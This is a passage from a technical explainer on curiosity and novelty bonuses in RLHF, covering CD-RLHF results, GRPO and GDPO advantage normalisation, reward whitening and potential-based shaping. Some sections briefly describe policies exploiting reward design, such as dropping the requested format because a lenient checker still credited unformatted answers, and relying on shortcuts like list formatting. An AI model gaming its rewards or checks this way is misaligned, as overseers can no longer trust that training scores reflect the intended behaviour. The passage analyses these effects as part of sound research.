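The paper's formula makes this worse by dividing by σ², although the text defines σ as the standard deviation, so errors ten times smaller would produce bonuses ten times larger. This may be a misprint. The printed formulas are also inconsistent, squaring the prediction error in the predictor's training loss but not in the reward. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would have to guess the intended formulas.

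Gaps like these are common. *RLeXplore*, which implements eight intrinsic rewards for general reinforcement learning, reports that researchers have studied the implementation details of such rewards too little and follow no common standard. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* discusses whitening as a detail of ordinary preference training, so whitening isn't specific to curiosity.

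Normalising the bonus didn't remove the need for a small η. Sun and colleagues list as a limitation that the intrinsic rewards were much larger than the extrinsic ones, and they chose small weights to compensate. Part of the mismatch arises because the bonuses add up over many tokens. In the five-token example, the whitened bonuses have an average absolute size of 0.8. At that size, the bonuses and penalties in a 282-token answer, the average length of preferred answers in their second dataset, would have absolute values totalling about 9 even after multiplication by 0.04. The reward model's average scores on that task were around −1. The bonuses and penalties mostly cancel over the whole answer, but they don't cancel at individual tokens, which the advantages depend on.

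### How much variety came back

Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset, which has about 93,000 human comparisons for training. The second was following general instructions, using UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so that feedback came from a model rather than humans. They used 20% of each dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. According to the paper, they tested the models by sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts, but the diversity script in the public code uses 500 prompts.

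On TL;DR, CD-RLHF raised Gemma-2B's distinct n-gram score (an n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens) from 0.213 under ordinary RLHF to 0.284. The reward model's average score also rose, from 0.90 to 0.95. The one-third increase in the n-gram score exaggerates the change in variety. The paper's main text describes the score as an average over sequences of one to five tokens, but the appendix defines it as a product of five fractions, and the reported numbers fit the product. If the five fractions were equal, each would have risen only from about 0.73 to 0.78.

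The paper also reports a related measure called EAD, which averages the fractions and adjusts for length. EAD was 0.735 with ordinary RLHF and 0.779 with curiosity-driven RLHF, an increase of 6%. The loss of variety under ordinary RLHF is also smaller on this measure, since EAD was 0.844 after supervised fine-tuning.

A fairer measure of the bonus is the share of the variety lost through RLHF that it restored. The table shows this share, calculated from the paper's TL;DR results, for both word variety and variety of meaning. Word variety is measured by EAD, and variety of meaning by the average similarity between embeddings of the ten answers.

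| Model | Word variety restored | Variety of meaning restored | Reward score, RLHF | Reward score, CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 41% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 13% | 6% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 8% | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 11% | 3.33 | 3.49 |

CD-RLHF restored much more variety of wording than of meaning in every model. This is to be expected from a bonus for choosing less likely tokens, because the policy can often earn it with a synonym. The method therefore helps someone who wants ten phrasings of a summary much more than someone who wants ten different ideas.

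Gemma-2B did better on UltraFeedback. Its EAD rose from 0.650 under RLHF to 0.742 with the curiosity reward, slightly above the fine-tuned starting model's 0.735, and it recovered about 40% of the variety of meaning it had lost. Across the models, the average gain over the four diversity measures on this task ranged from 7% to 14%. Reward fell slightly for two models, by 0.01 for Gemma-7B and 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases their method still produces less variety than supervised fine-tuning alone.

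A simpler change, raising β from 0.05 to 0.075, made Gemma-2B's answers more varied and lowered their reward scores, both with and without the bonus. Sampling at a higher temperature during training had a smaller effect. CD-RLHF produced more varied answers than RLHF at every setting compared.

### The sentence-level alternative

The obvious alternative to a token-level bonus is to reward variety between whole answers. Hong and colleagues did this in 2024 for red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Their method rewards a text for sharing few word sequences with other samples and for differing from them in meaning, and it adds an entropy bonus at each token. Sun and colleagues reimplemented it with the same PPO settings.

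This baseline matched or beat CD-RLHF in several comparisons. On TL;DR, it equaled CD-RLHF's reward score of 0.95 for Gemma-2B and scored higher for Llama-3.2-3B (3.54 against 3.49). For Gemma-7B, it had a higher distinct n-gram score (0.145 against 0.136) but a lower reward score (1.87 against 2.02). For Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, it had the higher reward score (−0.80 against −0.90).

CD-RLHF was ahead on most measures of variety. The baseline explicitly rewards differences in meaning, yet for three of the four models on TL;DR, its ten answers to a prompt were more alike in meaning than those from ordinary RLHF. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity was 0.734 with the baseline, 0.697 with RLHF and 0.685 with CD-RLHF.

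The comparison's setup may explain this. The training settings list one rollout, which suggests one sampled answer per prompt. If so, the baseline compared answers to different prompts, which differ in meaning anyway, and gave the policy little reason to vary its answers to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts suits red-teaming, where the goal is to cover as many kinds of attack as possible. A baseline that sampled several answers to each prompt and rewarded differences between them would have been a harder test for curiosity.

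### Which tokens should earn the bonus?

Limiting the bonus to less likely tokens was important for quality. Sun and colleagues varied the share of tokens that earned the bonus when training Gemma-2B on TL;DR, choosing the tokens at random for the larger shares. At 60%, variety rose by a further 3% on average. At 100%, variety was about the same as with the original 20%, but the reward score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, below ordinary RLHF's 0.90. The pattern on UltraFeedback was similar.

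A stricter rule, which gave the bonus only to tokens outside the policy's three most likely choices, produced a distinct n-gram score of 0.269. Limiting the bonus to tokens outside the top ten reduced the score to 0.261, which still preserved about two-thirds of the gain over RLHF. The reward score stayed at 0.94 or 0.95 throughout.

These results leave some doubt about how much the forward model contributes. Under the standard rule, a policy can collect more bonuses by choosing its most likely token less often, whatever the prediction error. The paper doesn't include a control that gives every less likely token the same fixed bonus without using the forward model. The run that gave bonuses to all tokens is some evidence that the forward model contributes, since it didn't use the rule and its answers were just as varied, but they scored worse than those from ordinary RLHF.

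The ablations also don't vary η, even though its value doubles from the Gemma models to Llama-3.2-3B. It is therefore unclear how sensitive the results are to this weight.

### Are the answers as good?

Most of the evidence on quality comes from the reward model used to train the policy, so a stable score doesn't guarantee stable quality. It does show that the bonus didn't stop the policy from optimising the preference reward, its main target. With Gemma-2B on TL;DR, CD-RLHF reached its final reward level sooner than training without the bonus, at about step 2,500 of 4,640.

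The differences in score are small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.05 higher wins a comparison 51% of the time, and the gap of 0.07 between the standard rule and the run with all tokens corresponds to 52%. By comparison, ordinary RLHF raised Gemma-2B's average score by 1.42 over supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to about 81%. The tables give a single value for each setting and don't show how much repeated runs would vary, so gaps as small as 0.05 are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

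MT-Bench is a better test because a different judge marks it. It consists of two-turn questions on subjects from writing to science, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of ten. The models trained on UltraFeedback all did better with curiosity than without:

| Model | RLHF | CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.98 | 6.08 |

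The improvement in all four models is the paper's strongest evidence that curiosity didn't damage quality. This evidence isn't fully independent of the training signal, because GPT-4 also supplied the scores behind the UltraFeedback preferences. When GPT-4 compared pairs of answers directly, CD-RLHF won between 22% and 33% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and the rest were ties or losses.

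The paper's other GPT-4 comparison and its human evaluation both asked which of two sets of answers was more diverse, so they don't measure quality. GPT-4 judged 50 prompts per dataset. On TL;DR, it chose CD-RLHF's set 58% of the time for Gemma-2B, 46% for Gemma-7B, 58% for Llama-3.2-1B and 56% for Llama-3.2-3B. On UltraFeedback, the average was 62%. With 50 prompts, 58% is 29 wins, and 50 fair coin flips give at least 29 heads about one time in six. GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so the 46% doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary RLHF won more often. The human annotators judged 25 prompts per dataset, with five answers in each set, and favoured CD-RLHF for every model. They were told to look for varied structure and paraphrasing, which fits the finding that wording changed more than meaning.

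No human rated the quality of CD-RLHF's answers in these experiments, and the samples in the paper suggest that human ratings are needed. One prompt is a Reddit post by a 23-year-old linguistics graduate who is considering a master's degree in speech-language pathology. The RLHF summaries repeat the same few facts. Some CD-RLHF summaries add useful ones, such as the degree's $40,000 cost and the poster's $23,000 salary. But one of them contains the non-word "grearndschools" and describes the poster as female, which the post doesn't state. Another changes the field of study to "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology".

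One example can't show how common such errors are, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 makes odd tokens more likely under any method. But the example does show a weakness of the diversity measures. A misspelling or an invented fact makes ten summaries less alike, so it raises the diversity scores just as a relevant detail missing from the other summaries would. The story-writing test has the same problem. Sun and colleagues had two of the models continue the opening sentences of 1,817 short stories. They found more variety with CD-RLHF on all four measures but reported no measure of story quality.

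### Later curiosity methods

Researchers have since used curiosity in other kinds of training. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to conversations in which the model has to adapt to a user it knows little about. Curiosity serves a different purpose there because the model can learn about the user from their replies, which summarization doesn't provide.

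*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses curiosity on tasks with checkable answers. It takes one signal from the critic and another from the perplexity of the policy's own answer, which is the exponential of the answer's average surprisal. The perplexity signal doesn't need a separate forward model, but it lacks the protection that CD-RLHF gets from giving its predictor the token that came next. Neither project repeats the TL;DR experiment, so neither can confirm its results.

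## How much does each term count after normalisation?

Sun and colleagues kept η below 0.1 because their curiosity bonuses were much larger than the preference rewards. But a reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the answers that the algorithm compares, not on its average size, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

### The same weight on two prompts

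Suppose GRPO samples four answers to each of two prompts, with η = 0.1. The novelty scores are the same for both prompts, and the preference rewards average 8 for both. The reward model gives similar scores to the answers to the first prompt and widely different scores to the answers to the second. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by taking its total, R + ηI, subtracting the mean total for that prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation of that prompt's totals.

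| Answer | Novelty I | R, first prompt | Advantage | R, second prompt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8.2 | 0 | 10 | +1.11 |
| B | 2 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 | +0.55 |
| C | 3 | 7.9 | −1.22 | 7 | −0.61 |
| D | 6 | 7.8 | +1.22 | 6 | −1.04 |

The novelty term makes up less than 4% of the average total reward. On the first prompt, it still gives the highest advantage to D, the answer with the lowest preference reward. On the second prompt, the advantages follow the preference reward.

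The relative influence of novelty is roughly η × σ_I / σ_R, where σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the novelty and preference rewards within the group. This is 1.18 on the first prompt and 0.12 on the second, a tenfold difference at the same η. If the policy's answers become more alike in quality during training, σ_R falls and novelty gains influence even though η is constant.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this dependence on variance as a general problem when GRPO trains on several rewards. PPO has the same problem, because subtracting a critic's prediction also removes the predictable part of each reward and leaves the variation.

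The spread of the total depends on how the two rewards move together as well:

Var(R + ηI) = Var(R) + η² Var(I) + 2η Cov(R, I)

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies this formula to a reward that combines accuracy and diversity. The diversity reward gives GRPO something to learn from when every answer in a group is correct or every answer is wrong. In these groups, the diversity weight η multiplies both the differences in reward and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. It therefore cancels out, and a weight of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a weight of 10.

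Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, but they can be close, as on the first prompt. The preference and novelty terms also vary in opposite directions there, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.08, less than half that of either term. Dividing by 0.08 turns a gap of 0.1 into an advantage of 1.22. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that negative covariance can shrink this shared denominator towards zero and turn noise into very large advantages.

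Normalisation can also cause problems when a preference reward is used alone. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation helps when a reward is reliable but does harm when scores are noisy and tightly clustered, as a reward model's can be. Leaving out the division improved results with such rewards and made little difference on maths problems with exact answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance, so, all else equal, a standard deviation ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger.

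Normalisation can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates what mix of two answers training with a diversity bonus settles on. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts this mix by up to 0.19, and the shift doesn't steadily grow or shrink as the number of answers per group increases. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the calculated values. A developer who chose the bonus to get a particular mix without accounting for this would therefore get a different one.

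### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the information GRPO loses when it normalises a sum of rewards. With two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, and a group of two answers, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of (−0.71, 0.71). An answer that earns both rewards when the other earns neither is therefore reinforced no more than an answer that is ahead on a single reward.

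The NVIDIA team proposes group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO). GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, takes their weighted sum, and then normalises that sum across the whole batch. The last step keeps the advantages at a stable size when developers add more rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. Before that step, with equal weights, totals of (0, 1) still give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), but totals of (0, 2) give (−1.41, 1.41).

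In the four-answer example, normalising each reward separately gives both prompts the same advantages. With η = 0.1, these are +1.00, +0.50, −0.55 and −0.96 before the batch step. *MO-GRPO* also computes a separate advantage for each reward, and shows that rescaling a reward then has no effect. If K rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the combined advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards.

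In one example, Liu and colleagues overstate how well GDPO's separate normalisation distinguishes between answers. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each has a total of 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they state that GDPO does not. But the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO also gives all three zero.

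When rewards take many values, summing them before normalising can give different results from normalising each one separately. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that when GRPO sums rewards first, an answer's advantage depends only on its total reward, given the other answers in the group. Normalising each reward separately can give different advantages to answers that reach the same total in different ways.

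Whether two answers with equal total reward should get equal advantages depends on what the weights mean. If a developer has decided how much a point of each reward is worth, the two answers are equally good and should get equal advantages. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that summing raw rewards follows this reading of the weights. GDPO instead divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on each prompt. This is convenient for novelty, which has no natural unit. A preference reward has one, since a gap of 1.39 always means odds of four to one. GDPO discards this unit by dividing by the group's standard deviation, and ordinary GRPO discards it too.

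### How well GDPO worked

Liu and colleagues trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. They also trained models on maths, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The figures in the table are percentages. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition.

| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
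|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool-call format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool-call accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool-call format | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME accuracy | Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

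The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. On AIME, both methods lowered the models' accuracy but made their answers much shorter. The share of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO. GRPO did slightly better on some easier tests. On the MATH benchmark, for example, the same model scored 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO.

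Leaving out the division by the standard deviation worked badly on tool calling. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format. This may be because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, the division enlarges their differences in format, and without it those differences stay small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* found that leaving out the division helped with noisy rewards, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings could hold, since the division keeps a large reward from outweighing a small one but also amplifies noise.

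Weights did not give precise control even with GDPO. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals, since the policy learns to write short answers within about 100 steps but takes much longer to improve its maths. They got better control by giving the length reward only for correct answers. A policy can often earn a novelty reward easily too, by choosing less likely words, so halving η might also have less effect than a developer expects.

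Olaleye and colleagues ran a partly independent check, using GDPO's code on a different tool-calling setup with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured accuracy on 500 held-out prompts, with partial credit and a maximum score of 1. With two rewards, GRPO averaged 0.479 and GDPO 0.474. With three, GDPO led with 0.446 to GRPO's 0.397, although GRPO's results varied a lot between runs. With four, GRPO scored about 0.519 and GDPO 0.516. GDPO's advantage therefore depends on the task and the set of rewards.

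Both papers used rewards for correctness, format, length and similar properties. Neither tested an intrinsic reward or a reward model trained on human preferences, so applying their findings to R + ηI is an inference. Two other papers make that inference more plausible. Ye and colleagues at Apple used GDPO's normalisation for image captions, with continuous scores from AI judges for correctness, completeness and language, and report better results than with GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) used the same normalisation to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on several rewards from the model's internal feedback. Accuracy stayed near its peak through training when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when only their sum was normalised.

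### Near-identical answers

Normalising a novelty bonus separately exaggerates small differences when the policy's answers are almost the same. Suppose four paraphrases have novelty scores of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.015. The gaps between them are a thousand times smaller than those between 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the earlier example. After division by the standard deviation, both groups have the same normalised scores of −0.93, −0.46, 0 and +1.39. The policy therefore gets as large a novelty bonus for a trivial change of wording as for a different idea.

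Paraphrases would have little effect on a sum of the raw rewards. With η = 0.1, the most novel response gains only 0.0005 over the least novel, which matters only if their preference rewards are nearly tied.

Yes-or-no rewards avoid this problem. When all four answers have the right format, the format reward has no variance and contributes nothing to the update. Novelty scores almost always differ, so normalisation keeps the novelty bonus at full strength however similar the answers become. A policy that has lost most of its variety would then get many of its novelty rewards for differences no reader would notice.

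Olaleye and colleagues describe the same effect with a length reward. The reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among the answers that qualified for it, yet GDPO scaled the differences within each group up to full size. They suggest that part of GDPO's update may therefore come from noise, but they did not test this separately.

A developer could instead divide novelty by its standard deviation over the whole batch. The paraphrases would then get small bonuses as long as other prompts produced more varied answers. The version that Olaleye and colleagues tested also subtracts the batch average instead of the group average, so answers to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages regardless of their quality. With two rewards, the average training reward over three runs was 0.965 under this normalisation and 0.986 under GDPO. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the batch standard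 deviation would avoid favouring answers to easy prompts. A developer could also add novelty after normalising the main reward, as ExTra does on tasks with checkable answers.

### When preference and novelty are correlated

Giving both rewards the same spread still doesn't make η the whole story. If the answers that people prefer tend to be familiar ones, rewarding preference also discourages novelty. For normalised rewards A_k with weights w_k, Olaleye and colleagues give the covariance between the combined signal S and reward k as

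Cov(S, A_k) = w_k + Σ w_j ρ_jk

where the sum runs over the other rewards j, and ρ_jk is the correlation between rewards j and k.

Suppose preference has weight 1, novelty has weight 0.3 and their correlation is −0.5. The combined signal's covariance is then 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 with preference and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 with novelty. Answers with above-average novelty tend to get below-average advantages, so training tends to discourage novelty even though its weight is positive.

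The bonus still has an effect. Without it, the covariance with novelty would be −0.5. With it, the more novel of two answers with equal preference rewards gets the higher advantage. But novel answers benefit on average only if η exceeds 0.5. A developer who sees variety fall during training therefore can't conclude that the bonus has failed, because the bonus may be slowing the decline.

Correlation between rewards also affects training when GRPO normalises their raw sum, because the denominator includes their covariances, which depend on scale as well as correlation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which the advantage responded more to a weak correlation involving a large-scale reward than to a strong correlation between two smaller-scale rewards.

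Olaleye and colleagues try to remove the effect of correlation by whitening the rewards. They subtract the mean and divide by the spread, which is all that whitening means in curiosity-driven RLHF, then transform the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components that stay as close as possible to the originals. They apply the chosen weights to those components. In the example above, this would raise the weight on normalised novelty from 0.3 to about 0.63 and make the covariance with novelty slightly positive, at 0.03.

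Whitening is risky when rewards are positively correlated. For two rewards with weights a > b > 0, the weight that whitening gives to the second is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit, and the weight becomes negative when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The policy then earns reward for reducing something that the developer meant to encourage. With starting weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation is above 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01.

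The reversal occurred in an experiment on school maths problems. The model got one reward for a correct answer, with weight 1, and another for a correct answer in the requested format, with weight 0.3. Early in training, nearly every correct answer was in the requested format, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. Correct answers without the format then got the largest advantages. They were easy to produce, because the checker accepted the last number in the text if it found no formatted answer. Over the run, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. With GDPO, both averages reached 0.86.

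The correlation fell quickly once the policy began dropping the format, so a rule based on the latest batch would soon have stopped penalising the format. But the method used a slowly changing average of past correlations, so the penalty lasted beyond step 50. The format reward had already fallen to 0.28 by then.

Opposed rewards can't cause this reversal, because the threshold is positive whenever both weights are positive. The risk is greater when a developer adds two intrinsic rewards that measure nearly the same thing, such as surprisal and a novelty predictor's error, and gives them different weights.

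Whitening raised the training reward on tool calling. With three rewards, the average was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, and whitening was ahead in all seven runs. With four rewards, the average was 3.9% higher over three runs. But the gains did not carry over to held-out accuracy, which was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446 with three rewards and about 0.486 against 0.516 with four. The method also replaced GDPO's group normalisation with batch normalisation, and no experiment with three or four rewards separated the effects of the two changes. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy.

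### Transforming the rewards before adding them

Normalisation rescales a reward, but it doesn't alter how much a gain at the bottom of the scale counts relative to a gain at the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed changing this by replacing a preference reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), not a standard deviation, and r_ref is the score of a good-enough reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that raters prefer the answer to the reference. u rises almost one for one with r when r is well below r_ref, and is nearly flat when r is well above it.

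For example, suppose raters would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is only about 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a learned reward model may not measure it reliably.

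The transformation also makes the sum of two rewards equal to the log-probability that an answer is good on both counts, if the two judgements of a given answer are independent. This is because adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. An answer that beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness has a product of 0.81. An answer with rates of 45% and 99% has a product of about 0.45, although the raw rewards of the two answers have the same sum.

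Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, training it to be helpful and harmless. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed rewards did better than those trained on the raw ones, according to evaluators that hadn't supplied the training reward. They also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the transformation were necessary, since subtracting the reference alone changed nothing and using the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

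Both of their rewards came from human preferences. With a novelty bonus, a developer could transform R and leave I unchanged. The slope of u is about 0.95 when R is three points below the reference and 0.05 when it is three points above. With a fixed η, the bonus would therefore count for about 20 times as much relative to a point of R among very good answers as among poor ones. This seems sensible, though nobody in these experiments tried it. GDPO would undo much of the effect. If all the answers in a group were well above the reference, dividing their transformed scores by a small standard deviation would restore the differences that the transformation had shrunk.

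### Changing η during training

Since normalisation stops a novelty bonus from fading by itself, a developer who wants less novelty reward later in training must reduce η.

The best schedule for η depends on the purpose of the novelty bonus. If the bonus is meant to help the policy find good answers, η can start high and fall to zero, so that the final steps optimise only the preference reward. If it is meant to produce a model that gives varied answers, lowering η to zero could let preference training narrow them again.

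The direct evidence on schedules comes from simple simulated agents. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used PPO to train agents to fetch keys and open doors on a small grid. Besides the task reward, the agents received small bonuses for causing any change in their state, for visiting unfamiliar states and for being near the goal. Evolutionary algorithms searched for schedules that set the weights of these three bonuses at five points in training, and ten new runs tested the best schedule each algorithm found.

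On the harder task, the four evolved schedules scored between 0.672 and 0.744 on average, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. On the easier task, one schedule scored 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone, and the rest did worse. Two of them scored 0.266, with seven of the ten runs failing completely. The search on this task also stopped improving after its first set of random candidates, so evolution contributed little there.

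All the evolved schedules gave novelty the largest weight at the start, but several also did so at the end, so they aren't evidence that novelty should always fade. Fixed equal weights scored zero on both tasks. One possible reason is that the agent receives the bonuses for changing state and staying near the goal at every step, so it loses further bonuses by finishing the task. The differences on the harder task are no larger than the typical variation between runs, and the paper reports no significance tests.

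For language models, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* combines GDPO with a weight that gradually increases rather than decreases. The weight applies to a reward based on a graph of facts relevant to the question. That reward assesses what the model writes, so the reason for introducing it slowly may not apply to a novelty reward.

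## Does the added term change which answer is best?

The weight on an intrinsic reward determines how strongly it affects each update. Whether the reward also changes the result of training depends on the policy that training would reach if it continued until no further improvement was possible. If each answer's intrinsic reward stays fixed, an exact formula gives that policy.

### The best policy under a fixed bonus

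For a single prompt, let G(y) = R(y) + ηI(y) be an answer's total before the KL penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) G(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(G(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives G(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. After substituting this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and what remains is

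β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref exp((R + ηI)/β).

The bonus multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(ηΔI/β), where ΔI is the first answer's bonus minus the second's, so its effect depends on η/β, not just η. For Gemma-2B, Sun and colleagues used η = 0.04 and β = 0.05. If their bonus had been fixed, a difference of 1 between two answers' total bonuses would have multiplied the odds by 2.2, and a difference of 5 by about 55.

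In the following made-up example, β = 0.5. Answer A is the usual one, B is slightly worse and a little unusual, and C is bad and very unusual. The last three columns give the best policy's probabilities.

| Answer | π_ref | R | I | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

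At η = 0.2, the bonus has roughly the effect a developer would want. B becomes more common, C stays below 1%, and the average preference reward falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. At η = 1, the worst answer is the most likely and the average preference reward is 0.23.

Most of this change happens at higher values of η. C's probability is only 3.5% at η = 0.5, and C becomes the most likely answer at about η = 0.98. C has the highest total reward once η passes 0.76, but the reference model delays the switch. A developer who raises η gradually and sees little harm at each step could therefore be close to a setting that does a lot of harm.

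### An entropy bonus keeps the order

An entropy bonus isn't fixed, because an answer contributes −log π(y) and this shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. Splitting the KL penalty into its entropy and reference parts turns the objective into

E[R + β log π_ref] + (β + η) H(π)

This is the earlier problem with a uniform reference model, R + β log π_ref in place of G, and β + η in place of β. The best policy is therefore proportional to

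exp((R + β log π_ref) / (β + η))

Raising each of the best probabilities at η = 0 to the power β/(β + η), then rescaling them to add up to 1, gives the same policy. With η = 0.5 in the example, the power is one half and the probabilities become 0.59, 0.38 and 0.03. Raising probabilities to a positive power doesn't change their order, so an entropy bonus can't make the worst answer the most likely, however large η is.

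The added term can still make bad answers common as a group. Suppose that at η = 0 the policy gives one good answer 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among a million bad ones. When η equals β, the good answer is still the most likely single answer, but its probability falls to about 1%. This risk applies to language models because there are far more bad texts than good ones.

### Added rewards that cancel out

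Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. They assign every state s a score Φ(s), which they call a potential. The added reward for a step is the change in that score:

F_t = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. For text, s_0 is the prompt and s_T is the finished answer of T tokens. The discounted total of the added rewards is

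(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + (γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)) + … + (γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}))

Every term except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential of every finished answer is zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the prompt, so every answer to that prompt gets the same total. Adding the same total to every answer's reward multiplies the numerator and Z in the formula for π* by the same factor, which cancels.

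Suppose γ = 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.5. One three-token answer passes through states with potentials of 0.8 and 0.3 before ending at 0, so its added rewards are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.3. Another passes through 0.1 and 0.9, so its added rewards are −0.4, +0.8 and −0.9. The added rewards sum to −0.5 for both answers.

The condition on the final state is necessary because without it the total includes Φ(s_T), which is an ordinary bonus for the finished answer. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other added reward, unless it only rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

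This guarantee limits the usefulness of shaping. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every answer's total, and that constant cancels out of GRPO's usual advantages, so the shaping has no effect there. It can help only when the algorithm gives separate credit to tokens or turns.

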